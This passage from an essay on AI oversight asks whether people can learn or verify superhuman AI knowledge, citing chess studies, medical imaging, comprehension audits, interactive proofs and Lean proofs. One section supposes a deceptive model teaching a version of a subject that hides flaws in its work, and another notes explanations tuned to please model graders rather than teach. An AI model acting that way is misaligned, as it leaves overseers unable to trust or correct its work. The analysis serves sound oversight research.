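Roycroft's correspondents looked at the same 71 moves but disagreed on whether the play had stages and where they began. One found the play very hard to understand and saw no stages, though he noticed some recurring features, such as the queen suddenly moving far from the black pieces to control important squares. Another saw three stages, in which White frees the king in 10 moves, slowly squeezes the black pieces for 33, and drives them toward a corner in the last 28. The longest reply also divided the play into stages, but put the breaks after moves 5, 24 and 60.

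The man who wrote the longest reply, with more information from the computer, doubted his own division of the solution into stages. He thought the whole solution might be one long maneuver, which people break into pieces because even the best of them can hardly see a tenth of the way through it. He recognized many of White's short maneuvers as old ones, including pins, forks and a way of losing a move with the king. But he could not find a pattern that a player could use to decide which one to play when, and he suspected there was none.

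If he was right, the obstacle is calculation. A person could understand each short maneuver and still be unable to choose among them, because the choice depends on consequences dozens of moves away. Players could then win with a computer that looked ahead for them, but would fail again without it. People can't carry out AlphaGo Zero's search for the same reason.

Yet the same respondent thought human players could still learn to win the ending. They would never win as quickly as the computer, but they only needed an organized procedure that worked, and a teacher could devise patterns for them, "real or imaginary." He also thought the computer had already made its most important contribution by showing that White can win unless Black reaches one particular defensive setup. Players who knew this would try to win positions they might once have given up as drawn.

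### Concepts that people may be unable to form

The player who wrote the longest reply had noted only maneuvers that were already known. He admitted that he thought the computer might also have used unknown ones, and that he might have missed them because they were unknown. A player would have written the same thing whether he had not yet formed the right concept or never could. Philosophers have long asked whether there are concepts that no human could form.

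In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, Colin McGinn called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A monkey's mind, for instance, is closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn argued that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness and that human minds are closed to it. His reasoning was that we know consciousness through introspection, which gives us no access to the brain, and know the brain through the senses, which don't reveal consciousness. He also thought that theorizing about what we observe in the brain only ever gives us reason to introduce more properties of the same physical kind.

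The last step is the weakest, since physicists have often introduced concepts unlike anything people perceive. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people cannot understand one property, for reasons specific to consciousness. It gives no reason to think that people cannot understand what a superhuman system knows about chemistry or medicine.

Noam Chomsky made a more general argument in *Reflections on Language* (1975) and elsewhere, distinguishing *problems*, which people have some idea how to approach, from *mysteries*, which remain as obscure as ever. He reasoned that the human mind is a biological system, and that the same built-in structure that lets a child learn a language quickly from limited evidence must make other things hard or impossible to learn. A rat can learn many mazes but not one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction, and it would be odd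 if humans were the only animal without such limits.

This makes it likely that limits exist but doesn't show where they are, and a puzzle that has defeated everybody for centuries may still be solvable by humans. The comparison with rats also leaves out that people can write things down, build instruments and learn from one another, so what one unaided person can grasp is a poor guide to what people can come to understand.

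The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can explain anything that can be explained. A general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch holds that the brain is universal in this way too. Another kind of mind could then surpass ours only in speed or memory, and people can add to both with paper and machines. He also argues that believing in a part of the world beyond all human explanation is in effect believing in the supernatural.

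If the brain is universal in Deutsch's sense, a person could in principle carry out any procedure, but could do so without understanding it. The printed chess table is an example. Van Emden and Vellino compare it to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following instructions. In their simplified version, the person looks up each answer in a library. They calculate that nobody could build a library large enough for ordinary conversation. Thompson built one for a chess ending, and someone using it could beat any master without knowing why any of the moves were good. Deutsch could answer that understanding is also a computation, so a person could in principle acquire it, though that would leave open how long it would take.

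This dispute matters less in practice because overseers work to deadlines. Even if Deutsch is right that people will eventually explain everything a system knows, that doesn't help a reviewer who has until Friday, and the reviewer can be stuck even if McGinn and Chomsky are wrong. If people have seen the system's findings, had plenty of time and practice, and used every available aid, but still can't judge its work, then a protocol that relies on their learning has failed for now, whatever the ultimate reason.

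### More work than anyone can read

Even easy material becomes impossible for people to supervise if there is enough of it. Mathematicians, for example, already rely on computers to check some proofs that are too long for people to verify. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield in October 2026, argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

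Bodkin and his co-authors are concerned about AI companies that use AI to build more AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the results. A person can supervise and approve results without understanding them. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

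To measure the effect on reviewers, they examined public code from 224 organizations involved in AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Programmers on such projects submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can review and comment on before it becomes part of the program. The median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code at the end of the period as at the start (183% more). By then, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, and the true share was probably higher.

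Somebody other than the author still reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The clear exception was a group of 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in 2024 and less than 30% by 2026, though the fall was smaller among projects that stayed active throughout.

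By June 2026, the number of comments per thousand lines of code had dropped to 36% of its 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. If reviewers had kept writing the same number of comments while the code tripled, the rate would have fallen to about 33%, so the figures are roughly what one would expect if people had a fixed amount of attention to spread over more code. They don't show that anyone understood less, since a reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to say, and some code needs little comment. Public projects may also differ from the private work of the leading companies, where the danger is greatest according to the paper.

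Handing work to AI can also make people understand less of the part they do look at. The paper cites randomized experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which programmers learned a new software library. Those who used AI understood the library's concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average were not much faster.

Bodkin and his co-authors propose *comprehension audits*, in which an independent auditor examines the people responsible for a piece of work. The auditor picks an experiment or a change to a system, studies it, and calls in the team at short notice for something like a thesis defense. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails, without using AI to produce the answers. Each important aspect needs at least one team member who understands it. If the team fails, the company has to pause any release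 that depends on the work until the team has filled the gaps in its understanding and an auditor has confirmed it.

Auditors would handle the volume of work by examining only a sample. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random would give a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only one project in 20 would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits, so auditors would also need to look for warning signs.

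An audit is also close to the test for quantity in the table above. If a team fails, then passes after spending two weeks studying its own project, the work was within human understanding, but the team had produced more than it had time to absorb. If capable people still could not explain the work after months of study, another cause would be more likely. No AI company has yet tried the scheme, so nobody knows how often either outcome would occur.

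The audits make one large exception, which is that teams don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands, because otherwise nobody could pass. The rule is reasonable for a test of whether people have kept up with their own work, but it means a team could pass with full marks even if its model relied on something no human understands.

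## Teaching people what a machine found first

When a model relies on something that no human understands, people can try to learn it from the model. An overseer who learned it could judge the model's work in that area much as a clinician judges medical advice. This can work only if the model's advantage is knowledge that is new to people but that they can learn. It also requires a way to extract the knowledge from the model and a test of whether anyone has learned it.

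Michie proposed such a test in the 1980s. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) recounts that he described machine learning in terms of how accurately a program predicts and how well people can comprehend what it has learned. Accuracy was easier to measure, so researchers in the 1990s mostly dropped comprehension.

Michie's *weak* criterion requires only that a program improve at a task as it gets more data. The *strong* criterion also requires the program to express what it has learned in symbols people can read. The *ultra-strong* criterion requires that people who study what the program has learned perform better than people who study the data by themselves. The soybean rules met the strong criterion, since Jacobsen could read and use them. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, they would have had to make him better at diagnosing new plants than studying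 the same 307 plants on his own would have.

Later researchers measured this as the difference in performance between two similar groups. Both groups study the same examples, one with the machine's explanation and one without, and then work on new cases with no help.

*effect of the explanation = average score with the explanation − average score after self-study*

A positive result means the explanation helped, and a negative one means it did harm. Removing the help before the final test matters for oversight because a person who does well only with the machine may just be copying it. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment kept their assistant throughout the assisted questions, so their scores don't measure how much they learned.

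### Explanations that helped and explanations that hurt

The first experiments used inductive logic programming, in which a program takes examples and background facts and searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The rules are short enough to turn into sentences. Muggleton and colleagues used the method on a relational concept, one defined by how things relate to each other, as "grandparent" is. Participants couldn't work out the concept from examples, but they could apply the program's definition correctly once they had it.

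A machine's explanation can also leave people worse off. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people the Island Game, in which players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game is noughts and crosses, disguised so that participants would not simply play from memory. Each participant chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then faced the original 15 again, rotated and flipped. During training, everyone saw the right answers, and one group also got explanations in words and pictures, generated from rules that a program had learned.

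A pair is two of one player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In positions two moves from a win, the rule amounts to making a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. In positions three moves from a win, you make exactly one pair, chosen so that after your opponent blocks it you can make two pairs at once.

Ai and colleagues proposed that an explanation helps only if it falls inside a *cognitive window* with two limits. One limit concerns learning the rules. A learner has to pick the right set of rules out of all those that could be built from the same parts, and the number of candidates is

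*mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)*

where *n* is the number of rules, *m* the number of templates a rule can follow, *p* the number of concepts available, and *j* the most conditions a rule can have. With four templates, five concepts and two conditions per rule, there are 500 candidates for a single rule, 250,000 for a pair of rules and 125 million for a set of three. Somewhere along that curve people stop being able to take the rules in, and beyond that point, Ai and colleagues predicted, the explanation does harm.

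The other limit is on how much a person must keep in mind to apply a rule. Ai and colleagues measured this by counting the symbols the person has to track, and predicted that a rule would help only if this count was lower than for solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. The idea of a pair lowers the count because the player doesn't have to look ahead through the opponent's replies. The results supported the window set by the two limits. Compared with people who learned alone, people whose explanation fell inside the window did significantly better, and those whose explanation fell outside it did significantly worse.

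Those in the second group had studied a correct rule, so even an accurate explanation may not help an overseer. The order of lessons also matters. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), Ai, Langer and colleagues taught merge sort, a standard method of sorting a list, to people who had never programmed. Participants used a balance scale to arrange pieces of fruit by weight. Those who first learned to merge two sorted rows did better than those who began with the full task, and some rediscovered on their own how to divide a problem into smaller ones. Machine-learned explanations further improved participants' strategies.

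Experts had written the templates that turned the rules into sentences for these studies, a slow task they must repeat for every new subject. Language models could do it instead. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had a logic program learn to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The strategy is to choose the test that splits the remaining possible faults most nearly in half. Several language models then turned the program into plain English. Three models, two of which had also written explanations, graded the results. They preferred the models' explanations to those from the hand-made templates, which had helped people learn in earlier studies.

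The human learners got no significant benefit from the language models' explanations. Of the 144 people analysed, 40 studied alone, 62 received the language models' explanations and 42 received short ones written by experts. Everyone then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy of halving the possibilities works well on all three tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly on any of them. When Ai and colleagues looked only at the 56 people who had done well on their first trial, those who received the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those in either of the other groups. They hadn't planned that comparison in advance, so the result is tentative and needs follow-up.

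The models that wrote the explanations, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind current ones, and a newer model might teach better. It is more worrying that the graders mistakenly rewarded thorough, well-organized text, when the experts had written a few lines on the central decision. Some highly rated explanations also contained a critical error, and the researchers had to remove those by hand. A developer who trained a model to produce explanations that other models rate highly could end up with text that looks helpful but teaches nothing.

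In all these experiments, the researchers already knew what the machine would teach. Noughts and crosses, merge sort and halving the suspects are familiar to many people. The experiments therefore test whether a machine can pass on knowledge, but the gap between the learners and the machine was teachable from the start.

### Looking for unknown concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers have tried the same thing in chess with knowledge that no human had. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal workings for chess ideas missing from human play, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

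AlphaZero consists of a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that explores how the game might continue. Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers, up to 16,384 in the layers relevant here. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, represented by a second list of numbers, or vector, *v*. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, one multiplies each number in the position's list *z* by the matching number in *v* and adds the results to get *v · z*.

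To find such vectors without knowing what they were looking for, the researchers used the search. They started from positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably call for something the program learned late in its training. For each one, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and a continuation that it had considered and rated lower. If the preferred line follows a plan, then whatever the plan is meant to increase, such as the activity of the pieces, should be more present in that line than in the other at every step. This gives an optimization problem:

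*minimize ‖v‖₁, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t*

*zₜ⁺* is the network's list for the position after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *zₜ⁻* is the same for the inferior line. *‖v‖₁* is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in *v*. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the numbers to zero, so the vector uses only a few features of the position. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added inferior lines that branch off one or more moves later, because each extra comparison rules out vectors that fitted the first comparison by chance.

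A vector found in this way has no name or description. To see what it stands for, researchers can look for other positions where it separates the preferred line from the inferior one. Schut and colleagues call these positions *prototypes* of the concept, and each can serve as a chess puzzle whose solution is AlphaZero's move.

The method produces many vectors. Some represent things chess players already know, and others apply to only one position. The researchers therefore filtered the vectors twice, first for whether each could be taught and then for whether it was new.

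The first filter used an AI as the pupil. For each concept, the researchers searched copies of AlphaZero saved during its training for the latest one that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. That copy could play chess but did not seem to know the concept. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. In the examples they report, pupils that studied a concept's prototypes improved much more than those that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 rounds of study, a pupil did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of playing itself.

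This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the high figure to the choice of pupil, which had to be a copy that agreed with the finished program less than 20% of the time. They don't report that pupils studied these concepts and failed to learn them, so we can infer little from the figure about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge another program could learn, and even less about how much people could.

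For the second filter, the researchers passed both AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. They checked how well each concept vector could be rebuilt from patterns in each set of games, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 in every 1,000 passed both filters.

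An idea counts as "new" here if it fits AlphaZero's games better than those of grandmasters, so a plan that strong players understand but seldom choose might also count. Other evidence suggests, however, that chess networks depart from human ideas. AlphaZero's games produced a slightly wider variety of internal patterns than human games in the two layers the researchers searched (8,269 independent directions against 7,857 in one layer). In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the center from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65%.

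### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were among the top 0.004% of ranked players, and all held or had held world championship titles. Schut and colleagues chose them because AlphaZero's ideas were most likely to be just beyond what such players could find alone but within what they could learn with help.

Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, different for each player. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. No one told them which puzzles belonged together or described a concept in words, so they had to learn from worked examples, as chess students often do.

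In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to tempt Black into driving it away with a pawn, and then dropped back to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn push weakens the shelter of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn push. Players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they rarely combine the two for a slow, long-term advantage. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterward.

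All four players improved. The percentages below are those in an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Because a player who starts higher has less room to improve, the last column gives the share of the gap that each one closed:

*share closed = (after − before) ÷ (100 − before)*

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Share of gap closed |
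|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 42% |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 38% |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 22% |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 10% |

(The 2025 version gives the last score as 7 of 15, which doesn't match the gain of 6 percentage points printed beside it.)

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, which closes 28% of the gap. By the same formula, the novices who read one page about sexing chicks closed 59%, but they had a stated rule and only needed to recognize a shape. The 28% is a respectable result given that the grandmasters had to infer an unnamed idea from four examples and then find a move in a position they had never seen.

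The result is also fragile. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small. With eight rises, two falls and gains that come in whole puzzles, the standard error can hardly be below 0.3. With an error that large, the improvement would still probably be more than luck, but by a much narrower margin. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

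The larger problem is the lack of a control group. The players might have done better in the third phase because they had learned in the second that these puzzles reward strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players of this class look for strange moves anyway. They could have tested this explanation by giving some grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games to study, as they did with the AI pupils. Without that comparison, the study doesn't meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which the much more modest Island Game experiment met.

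This study counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues also counted the right move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong, which makes it less likely that lucky guesses inflated the scores. The scores still measure agreement with AlphaZero, which hardly matters in chess because AlphaZero is much stronger than people and anyone can test a move by playing on. In a fuzzy task, though, the same kind of lesson could pass on the model's mistakes.

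The study shows that at least the best humans can learn some of a superhuman system's knowledge, but it can't show how much they could learn. The researchers looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network, selected those that another program could learn quickly, and gave busy people a fixed amount of time. Roycroft, by comparison, had months for a single endgame and only partly mastered it.

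### Lessons that spread without the machine

Professional Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a strong Go program would have played. The professionals' moves improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and these new moves became associated with better play.

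This is better evidence of lasting learning than the grandmasters' puzzles, because professionals play tournament games without a computer. But it is less controlled, because nobody assigned some professionals to study with programs and others to study without them. A Go program also again supplied the standard of good play. Part of the gain may come from memorized openings, which a player can repeat without understanding. The new moves may also be less foreign than they first seemed. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the changes to Go openings look more gradual when viewed alongside the game's history.

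Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether people would keep a machine's discovery after the machine was gone. Their 1,155 participants earned points by choosing ten moves through a network of links, each with a reward or a loss. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because only those links led to later rewards of 400 points per move. People tend to avoid immediate losses, so they seldom find this strategy, but a simple learning program found it within minutes.

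The researchers arranged the participants in 30 separate populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Each player in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from, and watched that player's moves. Players knew that some of the others might be machines but not which ones. In the populations that started with machines, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine.

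In nine of those 15 populations, at least one person in every later generation used the winning strategy. In the other six, it appeared in the second generation and died out before the end. Of the 600 people in the populations without machines, only one discovered it, and four others learned it from that person. People in the populations that started with machines often seemed to understand the strategy as well as use it. In each later generation, about 30% to 50% of all players in these populations wrote that they were accepting losses on purpose, although the next generation never saw what they wrote.

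The machines' influence did fade. Populations that had started with them led by about 405 points in the second generation and about 229 in the last. The lesson was also about as easy to learn as a real discovery could be, since a person can state it in one sentence. Above all, players could see who had scored well. Being able to recognize that a machine discovery works is one of three conditions Brinkmann and colleagues give for it to take hold. People must also be unlikely to find it themselves and able to learn it.

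Overseers of fuzzy tasks would often lack the last of these. If nobody can score a system's advice, nobody can tell which of its ideas are worth learning, and people may pass on bad ideas as readily as good ones. Even an obvious advantage is not enough if the knowledge is hard to absorb. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, performs far better than people, and scientists can check its predictions in the laboratory. Scientists use it as a tool, but as of 2025, according to Brinkmann and colleagues, its success had not given people new intuitions about how proteins fold.

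### Eyes and X-rays

Attempts to learn from a machine can turn out very differently, as two discoveries in medical imaging show. In each case, a neural network could detect something in an image that specialists could not, although nobody had specified what it should look for.

In 2018, researchers at Google found that a network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. Eye doctors had not known that these photographs differed between men and women. Given one randomly chosen photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network rated the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

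Parsa Delavari, Gulcenur Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, investigated what a neural network uses to tell male retinas from female ones. They trained a network and studied images highlighting the regions that affected its decisions. Because these images can mislead, the researchers used them only as a source of ideas. They wrote down 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ and tested them all on new images. Nine survived, and five of those held up on another new set. In male eyes, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic nerve was darker.

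The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance or than 31 people with no expertise. Afterward they did significantly better. Like the grandmasters, they had learned something no human had known until a machine used it. But their lesson, unlike the grandmasters', did not depend on the network's output, because researchers had measured the features in patients' eyes and the correct answer was the patient's recorded sex. This kind of lesson is more useful to an overseer, because a doctor who has learned it could in principle notice when the network is wrong.

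It has been much harder to work out what networks detect in chest X-rays. Judy Gichoya, Imon Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on the same measure, even with images from hospitals that had not supplied training data. Radiologists can't do this. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but none came close to matching the networks' scores. Body mass index alone scored 0.55, and the pattern of diseases scored 0.61.

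The researchers also could not locate the information in a particular part of the image. The networks still did well when they were shown only part of the body, and when the researchers had filtered out so much of the image that a person could no longer tell it was an X-ray. The researchers therefore had no feature they could teach people to look for.

There may be a teachable feature that no one has found yet, so it is too early to call this skill beyond human reach. Some of the signal may also come from how the images were made rather than from the patients. William Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings used in taking and processing the images affected the networks' predictions. If hospitals image different groups of patients in slightly different ways, a network can detect those differences. People could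 understand this explanation but might never learn to see the differences with the naked eye.

For an overseer, the X-ray case is the more troubling of the two. A network trained to diagnose disease might use race as a shortcut, and a radiologist viewing the same image would have no way of noticing. Gichoya and colleagues could detect the networks' ability to identify race only because they could compare the output with the race patients had reported. They could confirm that the networks were right without learning how they did it.

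### Words for what machines know

Schut and colleagues taught with examples, which avoided having to describe the concepts in words. They found it hard to say what the puzzles for a concept had in common, and warned that their own descriptions might not capture it. They noted that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like old ones, because the words already refer to old ideas, so a really new concept may need a new word.

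Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, developed this into a proposal with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They want people and language models to share new words, some for human concepts that models should learn and others for machine concepts that people should learn. The words should be general enough to reuse but precise enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

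Both words convey to the machine ideas that people already understand, length and variety. Nobody in the demonstration learns a concept that only the model had. Teaching from machine to human is what would help an overseer, but it is harder, because people can make little use of a word until they can tell when it applies. They would probably need examples to learn this, as the grandmasters did.

In another 2025 proposal, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the model should do the teaching. A person would hold a long conversation with the model instead of examining it from the outside. The model would keep track of what that person understands and adjust its explanations accordingly. This might avoid the failure in the circuit experiment, where everyone got the same long text. The measure of success would be how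 much the person understands, which is close to Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

Kim and her co-authors acknowledge that the approach relies on a cooperative model, and they consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where the model might be deceptive. A deceptive model could hide a flaw in its work by teaching a version of the subject in which the flaw looks like good practice. The ophthalmologists had some protection because researchers had checked each feature on fresh images before anyone taught it. An overseer learning from a possibly deceptive system needs the same kind of check, from a source the system doesn't control.

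## Checking an answer without learning the knowledge behind it

An overseer can sometimes establish that a system's claim is true without being able to see why. This can work even when no teaching would close the gap between them.

### The color-blind verifier

A standard example from computer science involves a prover, a verifier and two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. The verifier is color-blind, so the balls look the same to him. The prover says they are different colors, and he suspects she is bluffing.

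He shows her one ball in each hand, then puts both hands behind his back. A coin that he tossed in secret tells him whether to swap the balls. He shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls look different to her, she can answer correctly every time. If they look the same, she can only guess, and she will be right half the time. The chance that a bluffer survives *k* rounds is therefore

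*1 ÷ 2ᵏ*

After ten rounds this is 1 in 1,024, and after 20 it is less than one in a million.

By then the verifier has very good reason to believe that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red. He could repeatedly ask the prover and check that she always picks the same ball, but someone who had the words "red" and "green" the wrong way round would also pick the same ball each time. The test also doesn't show that the balls differ in color. The prover could be telling them apart by a scratch that only she had noticed, so before the test he must make sure that the balls are otherwise alike.

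The test works because the verifier knows the right answer to every question he asks. He can't see color, but he knows whether he swapped the balls. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment didn't know the right answer when they repeated a question, so they could only see whether the assistant's answers agreed.

The test depends on the verifier hiding whether he swaps the balls and deciding at random. If a mirror behind him shows the swap, a bluffer can pass every round. If he swaps by habit instead of by coin toss, she may learn the habit and do better than guessing.

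### Certificates and interactive proofs

In the simplest case, a prover can supply a *certificate*, a piece of information that makes a claim quick to check. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them and confirm that 8,051 is not prime, without learning how the prover found them. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has such a certificate. "Quick" means that the number of checking steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

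Many claims have no known short certificate. A timetable without conflicts proves that such a timetable exists, but proving that none exists might require ruling out every possible timetable. The claim that White can force a win in chess is similar, because it covers every reply Black could make.

In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks the prover questions, some of them random, and decides from the answers whether to accept the claim. By convention, the verifier must accept a true claim from an honest prover at least two-thirds of the time, and a false claim at most one-third of the time, whatever the prover does. Repeating the procedure enough times makes both kinds of error as rare as desired.

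Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that the problems a quick verifier can settle by questioning a prover in this way are exactly those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need longer than the age of the universe. The theorem is known as *IP = PSPACE*, after the names of the two classes of problems. PSPACE includes deciding who can force a win in many board games, if the number of moves is limited. In principle, then, a verifier who could never analyze such a game could become almost certain who can win it.

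A method called the sum-check protocol shows how this is possible. Suppose a prover claims that a known formula *g* with 30 variables adds up to *H* when each variable takes the values 0 and 1 in every combination. That is a sum of more than a billion terms. The verifier asks for a formula *g₁(x)* in the first variable alone, which should give the sum over all the others. He checks that

*g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H*

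and then picks a random number *r*. The prover now has to justify the value of *g₁(r)* in the same way, with one variable fewer. After 30 rounds every variable has a number in place of it, and the verifier works out *g* for those numbers himself.

If *H* is wrong, the prover can pass the first check only by sending a wrong *g₁*. Both the wrong formula and the right one are polynomials, sums of powers of *x*, and two different polynomials whose highest power is *d* agree at no more than *d* values of *x*. The random *r* will almost certainly land where they disagree, which leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The last claim in the chain is one the verifier can calculate. If the highest power is 3 and *r* comes from about a million possible numbers, a false claim survives with a probability of at most

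*30 × 3 ÷ 1,000,000*

or about 1 in 11,000. The method works because an error in even one term out of a billion produces a polynomial that is wrong almost everywhere, so a few random tests are enough to find it.

The theorem doesn't require an honest prover or limit how much more capable the prover can be than the verifier. (Theorists have a similar result for debate, in which two provers argue in front of a judge.) But the theorem does require a verifier who never makes a mistake and whose coin tosses the prover can't predict. The verifier also needs an exact statement of the problem, because he has to evaluate *g* himself at the end, and nobody can write down a formula for something like good medical advice.

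### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to meeting these conditions. A formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory check one by hand, but Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formal proofs have so many steps that people generally use a computer. Lean is a widely used program for this, and its proof checker, the *kernel*, must accept every step.

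A formal proof is therefore a certificate that can be checked without the ability needed to find it, which may be more than any human has. In late 2026, AI systems produced several formal proofs of results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and people understand some of these proofs much better than others.

In November, the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to its paper, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system found the proof using an unreleased Anthropic model. The conjecture is that if a polynomial turns a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1, and that number varies enough, at least one of the bits must have a noticeable influence on it. This implies that quantum computers have no dramatic advantage over ordinary ones for yes-or-no questions about random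 inputs.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that human experts have gone through the AI's proof and understood it. The proof resolved a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, so the knowledge was new, but experts could learn it. There is also a complete version in Lean, which is useful because experts can be wrong. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be fallacious.

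The invariant subspace problem also has a short solution. It asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space leaves some smaller part of the space in place, as a rotation of a ball leaves its axis in place. On December 2, Anthropic released a counterexample found by its model Claude. Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) notes that the argument is only five pages long. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it, and *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that three independent checkers accepted the Lean version.

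The classification of finite simple groups is different because people had proved it first. Groups describe symmetry, and the theorem lists the basic groups from which all finite groups are built. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles, totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a 43.1-million-line Lean version, which dozens of AI agents produced in 24 days under human direction.

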